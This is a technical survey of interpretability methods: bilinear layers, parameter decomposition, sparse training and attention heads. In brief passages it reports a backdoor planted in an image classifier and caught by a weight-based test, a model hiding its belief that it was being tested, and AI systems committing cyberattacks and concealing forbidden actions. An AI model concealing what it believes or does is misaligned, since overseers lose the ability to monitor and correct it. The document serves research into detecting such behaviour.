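A single feature activates both eigenvectors equally and their contributions cancel, while two features together activate only the one with the positive eigenvalue. A single eigenvector can also compute XOR. For example, (1, −1)/√2 with an eigenvalue of 2 gives (x₁ − x₂)², which is 1 exactly when the two features differ.

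### Eigenvectors in trained networks

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, first applied this to image classifiers with one bilinear layer. For each handwritten digit, they set u to the direction that scores that digit and displayed the eigenvectors as images. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. The strongest eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8–0.9, and keeping only a handful of them preserved almost all of the accuracy.

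Pearce and colleagues studied one task where they knew the right answer. A network had to label an image "true" if it resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. Only one eigenvector had a large eigenvalue, and it showed the target picture. The negative also counts because the layer squares the overlap between the image and the eigenvector, which removes the sign. Other researchers had already solved this puzzle using several methods and some knowledge of the data. They worked on the original network, while Pearce and colleagues had to train a bilinear one.

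The main example in language is a negation circuit in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One SAE feature in the layer's output fires on words like "not" and promotes words like "good". The weights show that it depends on products of input features for negation words with input features that predict negative words like "bad". Neither kind of input feature has much effect alone. The interaction matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66, so the circuit works much like the AND in the table. An approximation that uses only the eigenvectors for these two eigenvalues has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation.

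Pearce and colleagues chose this circuit because it was clear. They also ran a broader test on three language models with up to 16 layers, where two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most output features on the tokens where those features were active. Correlations were generally lower on other tokens, so an approximation that predicts how strongly a feature fires can still be poor at predicting when it fires.

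The method still needs an SAE to supply the output directions. Because eigenvectors have to be perpendicular and features in superposition are not, one eigenvector can mix several features.

This method also becomes harder to use in deeper networks. The two-neuron example needed one interaction matrix, but each of that matrix's eigenvectors could serve as the output direction for the layer below, producing another matrix with its own eigenvectors. *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier paper by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), traced a two-layer image classifier this way and noted that the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially. With 300 dimensions, there are up to 90,000 per output after two layers and 27 million after three. TensorLens, covered in the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), avoids this growth by writing a whole transformer as a single linear operator, but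 the operator differs from one input to the next, as the local linear approximations do.

### Comparing layers by their weights

In the worked example, one neuron that multiplies x₁ by x₂ would have different weights from the two neurons but the same symmetric interaction matrix, so it would compute the same function. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use this to measure the similarity of whole bilinear networks, including ones with bilinear attention. Their measure compares the symmetric forms of the networks' weights and equals 1 only if the networks compute the same function, up to a positive scale factor. Computing it requires no test data and avoids writing out the enormous table of all products.

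As a test, they trained an image classifier to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. On ordinary images, measures based on behaviour did not detect the change, but the weight-based measure did and traced it to the output for 9. They also applied this measure to a two-layer language model.

Such a measure could in principle check whether a simplified version of a layer computes the same thing as the original, which transcoders leave open. But it weights inputs as if they followed a normal distribution in every direction, so two layers that produce the same outputs on all real text can still get a low score.

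*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies the same algebra to features themselves. Its features are quadratic functions of an activation vector instead of single directions, which suits properties that lie along a curve or circle. Individual features varied between training runs, but the input subspaces they covered were stable.

### What the change of architecture costs

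Bilinear layers are a realistic option because they lose little performance. In Shazeer's comparison they came close to SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues found the same loss for equal training time, and a slightly higher loss for equal data. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four models with about 500 million parameters and found almost no difference between bilinear and SwiGLU layers. The model that also used bilinear attention needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss, but it had about 10% more parameters, and smaller models did much worse with this change. Riggs therefore estimates that the true effect is anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better.

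Fine-tuning can also make a trained model bilinear. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg did this with TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, using little data. But the result is a new model, so an explanation of its weights may not apply to the original's. Even with a bilinear architecture, researchers still can't explain a transformer the size of GPT-2 small.

### Approximating an existing layer by a polynomial

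The remaining option is to leave the layer unchanged and find the quadratic function closest to it. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive formulas that give this function for both plain and gated layers without training. They assume that the inputs follow a multidimensional bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), which lets them calculate the necessary averages from the weights.

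For one ReLU neuron whose reading z has mean 0 and variance 1, the best quadratic is approximately

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.2 + 0.5·z + 0.2·z²

A quadratic approximation explains 97% of the variance in the neuron's output, compared with 73% for the best straight line. Approximating every neuron this way turns the layer into a quadratic function, so the eigenvector method applies again.

Belrose and Rigg tested the idea on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Their quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's output, even at the end of training. The linear approximation got sharply worse between about 500 and 4,000 training steps while the quadratic one barely changed, which suggests that the network was learning mostly quadratic features in that period. The linear approximation still captured something the network used, because the original network's accuracy fell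 below 50% when they removed the approximation's four strongest input directions from the images. The full formula for the quadratic required too much computation for realistic digit data, so they computed the approximation for simpler inputs and then fine-tuned it.

Language models are harder to approximate with a quadratic because many of their important neurons fire rarely. If a ReLU neuron's bias is so negative that it fires on only 1% of Gaussian inputs, the best quadratic explains only about a fifth of its variance. A quadratic bends gently everywhere, but the neuron's output is zero for almost all inputs and then rises. Gated layers have the same problem. *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) shows that a layer with ReLU gates is piecewise quadratic, with a boundary wherever a gate switches on or off, and a single quadratic for the whole layer smooths over those boundaries.

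## Splitting the weights into parts, and training sparse weights

Unlike a polynomial approximation or a transcoder, parameter decomposition keeps the original layer's neurons and splits only its weights into parts. Any selection of these parts is itself a set of weights that the original architecture could have.

### What the parts have to satisfy

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed the first version of the method. Current versions write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

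W = Σ_c u_c·v_cᵀ + Δ

Each part reads one direction, v_c, and writes one direction, u_c. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is what remains of the matrix after subtracting the parts, and training keeps it small. In an MLP layer, a part of W_in reads a direction in the residual stream and adds a pattern to the inputs of many neurons. A part of W_out reads a pattern of neuron activations and writes a direction to the residual stream.

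A matrix has infinitely many such decompositions, so the method adds requirements. The parts must sum to the original weights, which excludes some natural-looking choices. For example, a matrix might multiply every vector in a plane by 5, where the plane holds three features at 120 degrees to one another. A part of the form 5·v·vᵀ for each feature direction v would multiply that feature by exactly 5, but the three parts sum to a matrix that multiplies by 7.5. Shrinking them by a third corrects the sum, but then each part alone multiplies its own feature by only about 3.3. The matrix therefore has to count as one mechanism. In a discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, one participant defended this outcome, arguing that the method should leave a matrix whole if the network uses it as a single linear map. A matrix usually splits into many parts when the nonlinearity after it is on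 for only some inputs.

The model should also need few parts on any one input, and its output must stay the same when you remove any combination of the other parts, fully or partially. This is a stricter test than removing all of them at once. If two parts cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so the method has to count both as needed. The test also rules out lookup tables, in which each training text has its own part that gives the right output when every other part is off. They fail because the output is wrong when parts for other texts are partly on.

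Lastly, each part must be simple, because otherwise the whole network would qualify as a single part. Limiting parts to rank one helps, but a rank-one matrix can still combine two unrelated mechanisms. Training therefore gives a slightly larger penalty to one part that the model needs half the time than to a pair of parts that it needs a quarter of the time each.

### From attribution to adversarial removal

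Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from Braun and colleagues, used gradients to estimate which parts mattered on an input and kept only the highest-scoring ones. Each part was as large as the whole model. Goodfire later described APD as too sensitive to its settings and too computationally demanding to scale.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) introduced the rank-one parts and replaced the gradients with a second network. This network predicts each part's causal importance g, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). During training, SPD multiplies each part by

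m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. A part with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can take any strength. Christensen and Riggs (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to small transformers, and also applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small.

Random removal can miss serious errors. Suppose 10,000 supposedly unneeded parts each shift a score by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Random values of r typically change the total by about 0.3, but keeping only the upward half changes it by 50. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues therefore use an optimiser to search for the most damaging values of r. They call this method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

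The same example shows why requiring perfect robustness would be too strict. When a layer computes in superposition, its inactive circuits are expected to leave small contributions that mostly cancel, and the model still works despite them. An optimiser that could tune r to a single input could make these contributions add up instead of cancelling. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimiser use the same r for every text in a batch, so that it has to find flaws that are consistent across texts. They have no firm answer to how robust a decomposition should be.

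### A four-layer language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They split its 24 weight matrices, from both attention and MLP layers, into 38,912 parts. Only 9,972 of these ended up in use, and the model needs about 205 of them at an average token position. The second layer has only 848 parts in use, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in each of the others, and the researchers suspect that its decomposition is partly faulty.

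The table shows how well the parts predict text without Δ. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

| Parts kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, others at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

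The model with only its needed parts is thus clearly worse than the original, although the loss rises by just 0.23. Removing parts adversarially does more harm. The KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved, was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 40 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts matter a lot.

Transcoders trained in the usual way damaged predictions more than VPD did for the same number of active units, under three ways of counting units. But transcoders are normally trained on each layer's output, whereas VPD is trained on the model's final output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with VPD's objective, VPD lost its lead. With 16 active features per layer, and with every transcoder reading the original residual stream, the transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. However,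 they did badly in conditions they had not been trained for. Transcoders trained on the original stream raised the loss by about 3 when their inputs contained one another's errors. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in all the conditions tested, and this consistency is better evidence of its faithfulness than its earlier lead.

VPD also avoids feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. When given eight times as many parts, VPD used about the same number as before. When a transcoder dictionary was enlarged from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, 57% of the smaller dictionary's features had more than one close match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD.

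VPD finds a stable number of parts, but the parts themselves differ between training runs. The best matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for its write vectors and 0.52 for its read vectors. Ordinary per-layer transcoders reached 0.81, though transcoders trained on the final output reached only 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues think a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, finding a part in one run is weak evidence that the model has that particular mechanism and no other.

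### Closing an angle bracket

After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this prediction through the parts. Attention carries information about the open bracket to the position of "v", where a part of the third layer's W_in receives it. A part of the same layer's W_out promotes ">" directly and also feeds two parts of the fourth layer's W_in, one of which responds to closing delimiters in general. A part of the fourth layer's W_out then promotes ">" further.

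Removing the two W_out parts from the original model confirmed that they matter. The probability of ">" fell to 0.243 without the part in the third layer, to 0.158 without the part in the fourth, and to 0.046 without either. Much of the lost probability went to other delimiters, such as ")", so the model could still predict that something had to close but had largely lost the information about which kind of bracket it was.

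These parts belong to a circuit of 158 parts, found by requiring the prediction to survive adversarial removal of everything else. A weaker test, which requires only that the selected parts work on their own, gave a circuit of 14 parts. That circuit predicts ">" correctly but fails completely under adversarial removal. The weaker test can also hide a necessary step. Removing the second layer's attention output from the real model cut the probability of ">" to 0.015. In the 158-part circuit, the same change cut it to 0.021 under adversarial removal but left it near 1 when everything outside the circuit was turned off. Many published circuits rely on the weaker kind of test.

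### Changing one part by hand

If a part has a known role, editing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part of W_out that the model needs on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write vector with a direction that promotes the token "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked without further training.

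For comparison, they trained small low-rank additions (LoRA) to the same matrix to do the same job. With ten training examples, LoRA caused fewer side effects than the hand edit in the text around emoticons but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures. The researchers chose emoticons because several parts seemed to handle nothing else, so the result shows that such an edit is possible but doesn't show that most behaviours allow one.

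### What happens between the parts

The arrows in the bracket circuit measure how strongly one part influences another, but not by what function. Between W_in and W_out are the layer's 3,072 neurons, which the decomposition leaves as they were. If the parts of W_in read the values a_c, and U_ic is the weight of part c on neuron i, the neuron computes

φ(Σ_c U_ic·a_c)

plus any bias inside φ. Its output can depend on all the active parts together, and this is where new features arise.

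The input weights of the neuron ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) can form a single rank-one part. When only one feature is on, the neuron outputs 0 with or without this part, but when both are on, the model needs it. The part's causal importance is therefore the AND of the two features. A list of needed parts would include this part when both features are on, but it would not show the neuron's threshold, which produces the AND.

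In a real layer, thousands of neurons could each combine many parts in a different way, but Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason to expect little interaction between unrelated parts. If one layer both recalls the Eiffel Tower's city and adds months, interactions between the two circuits would cause mistakes, so training should discourage them. Related parts, and the few that are active almost everywhere, would still interact.

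The researchers roughly checked how strongly pairs of W_in parts interact by multiplying how much the parts write to the same neurons by how often they are strongly active together. Each score is relative to the part's score with itself. For example, two equally strong parts that share a tenth of their neurons and a tenth of their active positions would score 0.01. In the first layer, most pairs scored far below 1. Many of the high scores came from parts that the researchers had already grouped together, or from a few parts that interact with almost everything. The second layer, whose decomposition is doubtful, had particularly many strong interactions.

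The score doesn't measure whether an interaction changes the model's output or distinguish an AND from an OR. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not yet explained the network's computation, because the attribution graph can't be run without the original model. So far, VPD identifies the inputs and outputs of an MLP layer's nonlinear step better than it identifies how that step builds features.

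### Objections to adding up weights

The method assumes that separate mechanisms correspond to weights that add up. Shi and colleagues note that work on interference weights casts doubt on this assumption. It can fail when two mechanisms share a neuron. If one normally adds 0.5 to the neuron's input and is removed, the other must add 0.5 more to make the neuron fire. The original weights also include interference weights, which Transformer Circuits Thread describes as essentially noise. VPD can assign these to Δ or to parts that the model doesn't need, but only if removing them in awkward combinations does little harm.

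A reader of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raised a different concern, that VPD looks for parts that matter on few tokens, while the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind deception, might be active on many. One of the researchers replied that VPD had found two attention parts that the model uses on nearly every token, but that it would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if all of them were always active. The researcher added that the training loss does favour separating circuits that are common but not always active, but did not know whether the current method would succeed in practice.

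Scale is a more immediate problem. Shi and colleagues note that the decomposed model is 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the Gemma 2 models that have open feature dictionaries. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the computation needed by decomposing only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of texts.

### Tying the parts to features

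Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reached larger models by relaxing the requirements. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), approximates a matrix's output as

ŷ = Σ_c g_c·u_c·(v_c·x)

Each gate g_c is 1 when its corresponding feature is active in the residual stream and 0 otherwise. Training optimizes the features to reconstruct the stream and the gated parts to reconstruct the matrix's output, so gradients don't have to pass through the rest of the model. A transcoder-like method is the special case in which the same vector sets the gate and reads the input.

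Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models. In the interpretability test, a language model had to pick the one text of five that did not activate a part, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. In the editing test, they removed the parts most responsible for one feature and measured how selectively that feature changed, compared with removing random parts.

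| Matrix | Intruder found: ASPD | Transcoder form | VPD | Edit selectivity: ASPD | Transcoder form | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, W_in | 68% | 54% | 37% | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, W_out | 62% | 29% | 20% | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B, attention output | 57% | 60% | 22% | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

VPD scored near chance on both larger models, even when Cao and colleagues ignored its weakest activations. They trained these versions of VPD themselves, on single matrices, and it needs a lot of tuning, so their setup may partly explain the poor scores. On its own four-layer model, VPD had scored about as well as transcoders on a similar test.

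ASPD drops the two requirements that set parameter decomposition apart, because Cao and colleagues found that they had mixed or harmful effects. Its parts don't have to add up to the original matrix, and training doesn't test what happens when unneeded parts are turned back on. The gates also add thresholds that the original matrix doesn't have, so ASPD raises the same doubts about faithfulness as a transcoder.

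The method also reveals little about the nonlinear step. In one GPT-2 layer, Cao and colleagues linked a W_in part for broadcasters such as NBC and Fox to a W_out part for news in general. The basic score for such links multiplies how strongly the two parts are active together by the overlap between what the first writes and what the second reads, with no term for the nonlinearity between them.

### Training with sparse weights from the start

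The other way to get simple weights is to train a model in which most weights are zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, did this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they kept fewer weights as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder to spread a feature over many neurons.

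They trained the models on Python code and tested them on simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still worked with every other unit fixed at its average activation. At equal pretraining loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models.

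The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe neuron by neuron. In the first MLP layer, one neuron has positive weights from both kinds of opening quotation mark, so it detects that a string has begun. A second neuron has a positive weight from the double mark and a negative weight from the single mark, so the sign of its output shows which kind of mark opened the string. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it makes the matching closing mark more likely.

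Neither neuron has to compute a new feature in the strict sense. The two marks never occur at the same position, so the sum of their features already indicates a quotation mark and the difference gives its type. The example is good evidence that sparse training can produce readable wiring, but the MLP's nonlinearity contributes little here.

Sparsity also makes models less capable. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed recovers some of the lost capability, but the researchers had not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability.

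An explanation of a sparse model doesn't automatically apply to the dense models people use, so Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two at each layer. Changing the quotation-type value in the sparse model and translating the change through a bridge shifted the dense model's prediction as expected. These results are preliminary, and a bridge aligns the two models only between layers, so the dense model's neurons could still compute the same result differently within a layer.

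## Why MLP layers have been harder to interpret than attention

Researchers have long treated attention as the easier half of a transformer to interpret. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers without MLP layers, partly because attention heads posed problems that earlier work on image models had not faced, and partly because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far". They called this a major weakness of their work. Researchers have since found several ways to break MLP layers into parts, and attention has turned out to be more complicated than it looked.

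### What makes attention simple on paper

An attention head does two separate things. It chooses which positions to take information from, and it determines what information to move. The head's output at position i is

h_i = Σ_j A_ij·W_OV·x_j, with W_OV = W_O·W_V

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, and A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. W_V compresses x_j into a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and W_O writes this vector into the stream at position i. The weights come from

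A_ij = softmax_j(x_iᵀ·W_QK·x_j), with W_QK = W_Qᵀ·W_K

W_Q turns x_i into a query and W_K turns x_j into a key. Their dot product, which real models also rescale, is the score for the two positions.

With the attention weights held fixed, a head is a linear map, and so is any chain of heads. Elhage and colleagues could therefore multiply out every path through their models. For a model with one attention layer, the scores for the next token are

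W_U·W_E·t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij·(W_U·W_OV^h·W_E)·t_j

where t_j marks which token is at position j, W_E embeds it, and W_U turns the residual stream into scores. W_U·W_E is a table with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. It describes which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head has a similar table for how attending to one token changes the score of every other. Another table, W_Eᵀ·W_QK·W_E, gives the attention score for every pair of tokens. Together, the tables describe patterns of the form "A … B C", in which a head looks back from B to A and makes C more likely.

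With two layers of 12 heads each, there are 169 paths: one that skips both layers, 24 through a single head and 144 through one head in each layer.

An MLP layer between attention layers prevents the computation from being expanded into a sum of separate terms, one for each path. For example, if one path brings feature f₁ to an AND neuron and another brings feature f₂, the neuron's output depends on the two features together and can't be split into a term for each path.

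You can also make a ReLU layer linear by fixing which of its neurons are on, but there are far too many combinations to list. A layer with 2,048 neurons and a 512-dimensional input, as in the original transformer, can have more than 10^498 combinations. Attention weights vary continuously, so their patterns can't be listed either, but researchers can see the weights for a given prompt. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a head that attends only to the current and earlier positions has 5,050 weights, which fit in one picture.

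### Heads and neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

The dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, show how different the two kinds of layer are:

| | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 32 heads | 14,336 neurons |
| Units in the whole model | 1,024 | 458,752 |
| Parameters per unit | About 1.3 million | 12,288 |
| Parameters per layer | 42 million | 176 million |
| Share of all parameters | 17% | 70% |

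Almost all of the remaining 13% are in the input and output embeddings. The per-head figure is an average because groups of four heads share their key and value matrices.

A patient researcher could look at all 1,024 heads in this Llama model. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced a public website with pages for more than 36,000 heads from 37 models, which is less than a tenth of the number of neurons in the Llama model alone. There are fewer heads partly because each one is much larger, with over 100 times as many parameters as a neuron. But the MLP layers still contain about four times as many parameters in total as the attention layers.

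The neurons also share the residual stream. The roughly 229,000 neurons in the first half of the model can all write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, which is about 56 neurons per dimension. Elhage and colleagues expected such a bottleneck to be unusually hard to interpret.

### What a head's picture leaves out

An MLP layer's neurons form a privileged basis, but the numbers inside a head have no such special axes. If you multiply W_V by any invertible matrix M and W_O by its inverse, the product W_O·M⁻¹·M·W_V is unchanged, and so is everything the head does. The 57th number in a head's value vector therefore means nothing by itself. (Queries and keys have less of this freedom in models that encode position by rotating them, because the rotations single out particular planes.)

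Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that an attention head can also do several unrelated jobs without superposition. It can write each result along a different direction. A neuron always writes along one direction, so if it has two meanings, a later layer needs other neurons to tell them apart.

They found a clear case in one of the heads that help Claude 3.5 Haiku measure line width. The head attends from one line break to an earlier one, but also from "776" to "1" in 1776 and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. When the researchers tried other years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, which the pictures of these clusters had not shown.

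Another head is much harder to interpret. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The word "a" was irrelevant, but an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to it from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they replaced it with 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The mismatch between countries clearly matters, but it can't fully explain the weight of 0.87.

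### Explaining attention by pairs of features

Because attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, they leave out what Ameisen and colleagues call "why the model moved that information". In 2025, Anthropic researchers began to fill this gap by expanding the attention score into pairs of features. If the stream at position i is Σ_a f_a·d_a and the stream at position j is Σ_b g_b·d_b, the score is

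Σ_a Σ_b f_a·g_b·(d_aᵀ·W_QK·d_b)

An attention score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of a feature at the query position and a feature at the key position. Each term is large only if both features are active, so it works like an AND across two positions. The algebra is the same as in a bilinear MLP layer. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 nonzero terms.

A few terms are often enough to suggest an explanation. Luger and colleagues found a head that, in a poem, attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest pair was a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break as the next token. This is the same operation as ordinary copying from earlier text, except that the head matches sounds instead of identical tokens.

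Feature pairs can also explain behaviour that a graph with frozen attention would miss. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes 129 two-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a statement of harmful intent to each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Harm features on the key side interacted with a refusal feature on the query side, which lowered the attention scores for the correct answer. Steering against that refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, but the intervention is good evidence that the feature contributes to the wrong answers.

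### One behaviour across several heads

Attention heads might not be the right units even when their attention patterns look simple. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues applied parameter decomposition (VPD) to the query and key matrices of a four-layer model. The method allowed each rank-one part to extend across all the heads in a layer, and most of them did. This is weak evidence on its own, because a part could have weights in a head without affecting what the head does.

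The researchers therefore tested a familiar behaviour, attending to the previous token. One head in the second layer gives about 60% of its attention to that token, and other heads in the layer also attend to it. They found one query part and one key part whose interaction raises the scores of nearby positions in many of these heads. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended there strongly, while removing any other query part had almost no effect.

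The model uses these two parts on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens, so their interaction is a nearly constant preference for nearby positions. The same query part also interacts with a more selective key part that responds to punctuation, line breaks and words such as "and", and this interaction directs most of the heads towards boundaries in the text. Another pair detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is", which shows that attention can begin to detect a combination of words before any MLP neuron does.

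Weak evidence suggests that the heads that attend to the previous token mostly differ in what information they read from it. If so, the model may use several heads because each can carry only a limited amount of information.

A month after these results appeared, Luger and colleagues wrote that they had no confirmed example of an attention feature spread over several heads in a real large language model. They were looking for a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but clear from several together. The previous-token behaviour doesn't quite meet that standard, because its strongest head is easy to recognise alone, but the ablation shows that studying only that head would miss much of the mechanism.

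### Units, interactions and checks

A layer can be harder to interpret because the right units are harder to find, their interactions are harder to describe, or the description is harder to check. Attention is no longer easier than MLP layers in every one of these ways.

Finding units in MLP layers now looks easier. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in a one-layer model for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of 14. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in the much newer Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata argues that neurons that seem to mix meanings arbitrarily often started with one meaning and added related ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself".

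Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how much weight you give to weak activations and on what counts as one job. The percentages also measure whether a person or a tool can name what a neuron responds to, which is only part of explaining how the layer computes it. Still, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reach a similar conclusion about other open models, finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once.

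When neurons are not good units of analysis, researchers can train a transcoder. Luger and colleagues say nobody knows how to do the equivalent for attention. Existing methods for attention learn output features that each write along one direction, so they split a general operation such as copying into many features. They also leave the part that determines where to attend as complicated as before.

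Interactions between features are still harder to describe in MLP layers than in attention. An attention score is exactly a sum over pairs of features, while a neuron's output can depend on all its active inputs together. Some of this difference comes from the choice of nonlinearity, since a bilinear MLP layer's output can also be written as a sum over pairs of features.

However, the softmax makes attention more complicated than its scores. Suppose there are only two tokens, and a head gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1. A receives 88% of the attention. Without A, B receives all of it, although B's score hasn't changed. A head could use this to implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B". Luger and colleagues have so far examined one pair of positions at a time, which cannot reveal such a rule.

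Descriptions of attention heads are easier to check because researchers can predict an attention weight and then look at it. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head from the Zambia example attends to places that don't belong together. They generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's learned weights also supported their suspicion. The country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine −0.47) and was almost perpendicular to those of other cities.

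On ordinary text, many of the same head's strongest examples did not clearly fit the rule, and some weren't about places. So a test on purpose-built sentences can confirm one mechanism without explaining everything the head does. Researchers can test MLP neurons just as directly when they know what the layer should compute, as with the 28 addition neurons in Llama. When they use a transcoder, they must also check that it works the same way as the MLP layer it replaces.

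### Anthropic's change of priorities

Better units have not yet led to a complete explanation of a large model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining models through their components and interactions, which had proved difficult. The team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

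Some of Lindsey's reasons for moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical work have little to do with the difficulty of MLP layers or attention. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers may catch fewer issues by reading what a model writes. The team also has to investigate actual misconduct by AI systems, including cyberattacks on real targets and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

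Translating internal activity into text has been easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a residual-stream vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic now builds production monitors on tools of this kind, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

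Such a description can identify what a vector contains without identifying which heads or neurons produced it. It could also be plausible but wrong, because the training rewards only accurate reconstruction. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods.

Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, and the neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's write vector to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. Both uses depend on knowing when a neuron fires and what it writes, but not how earlier layers built the features it reads.
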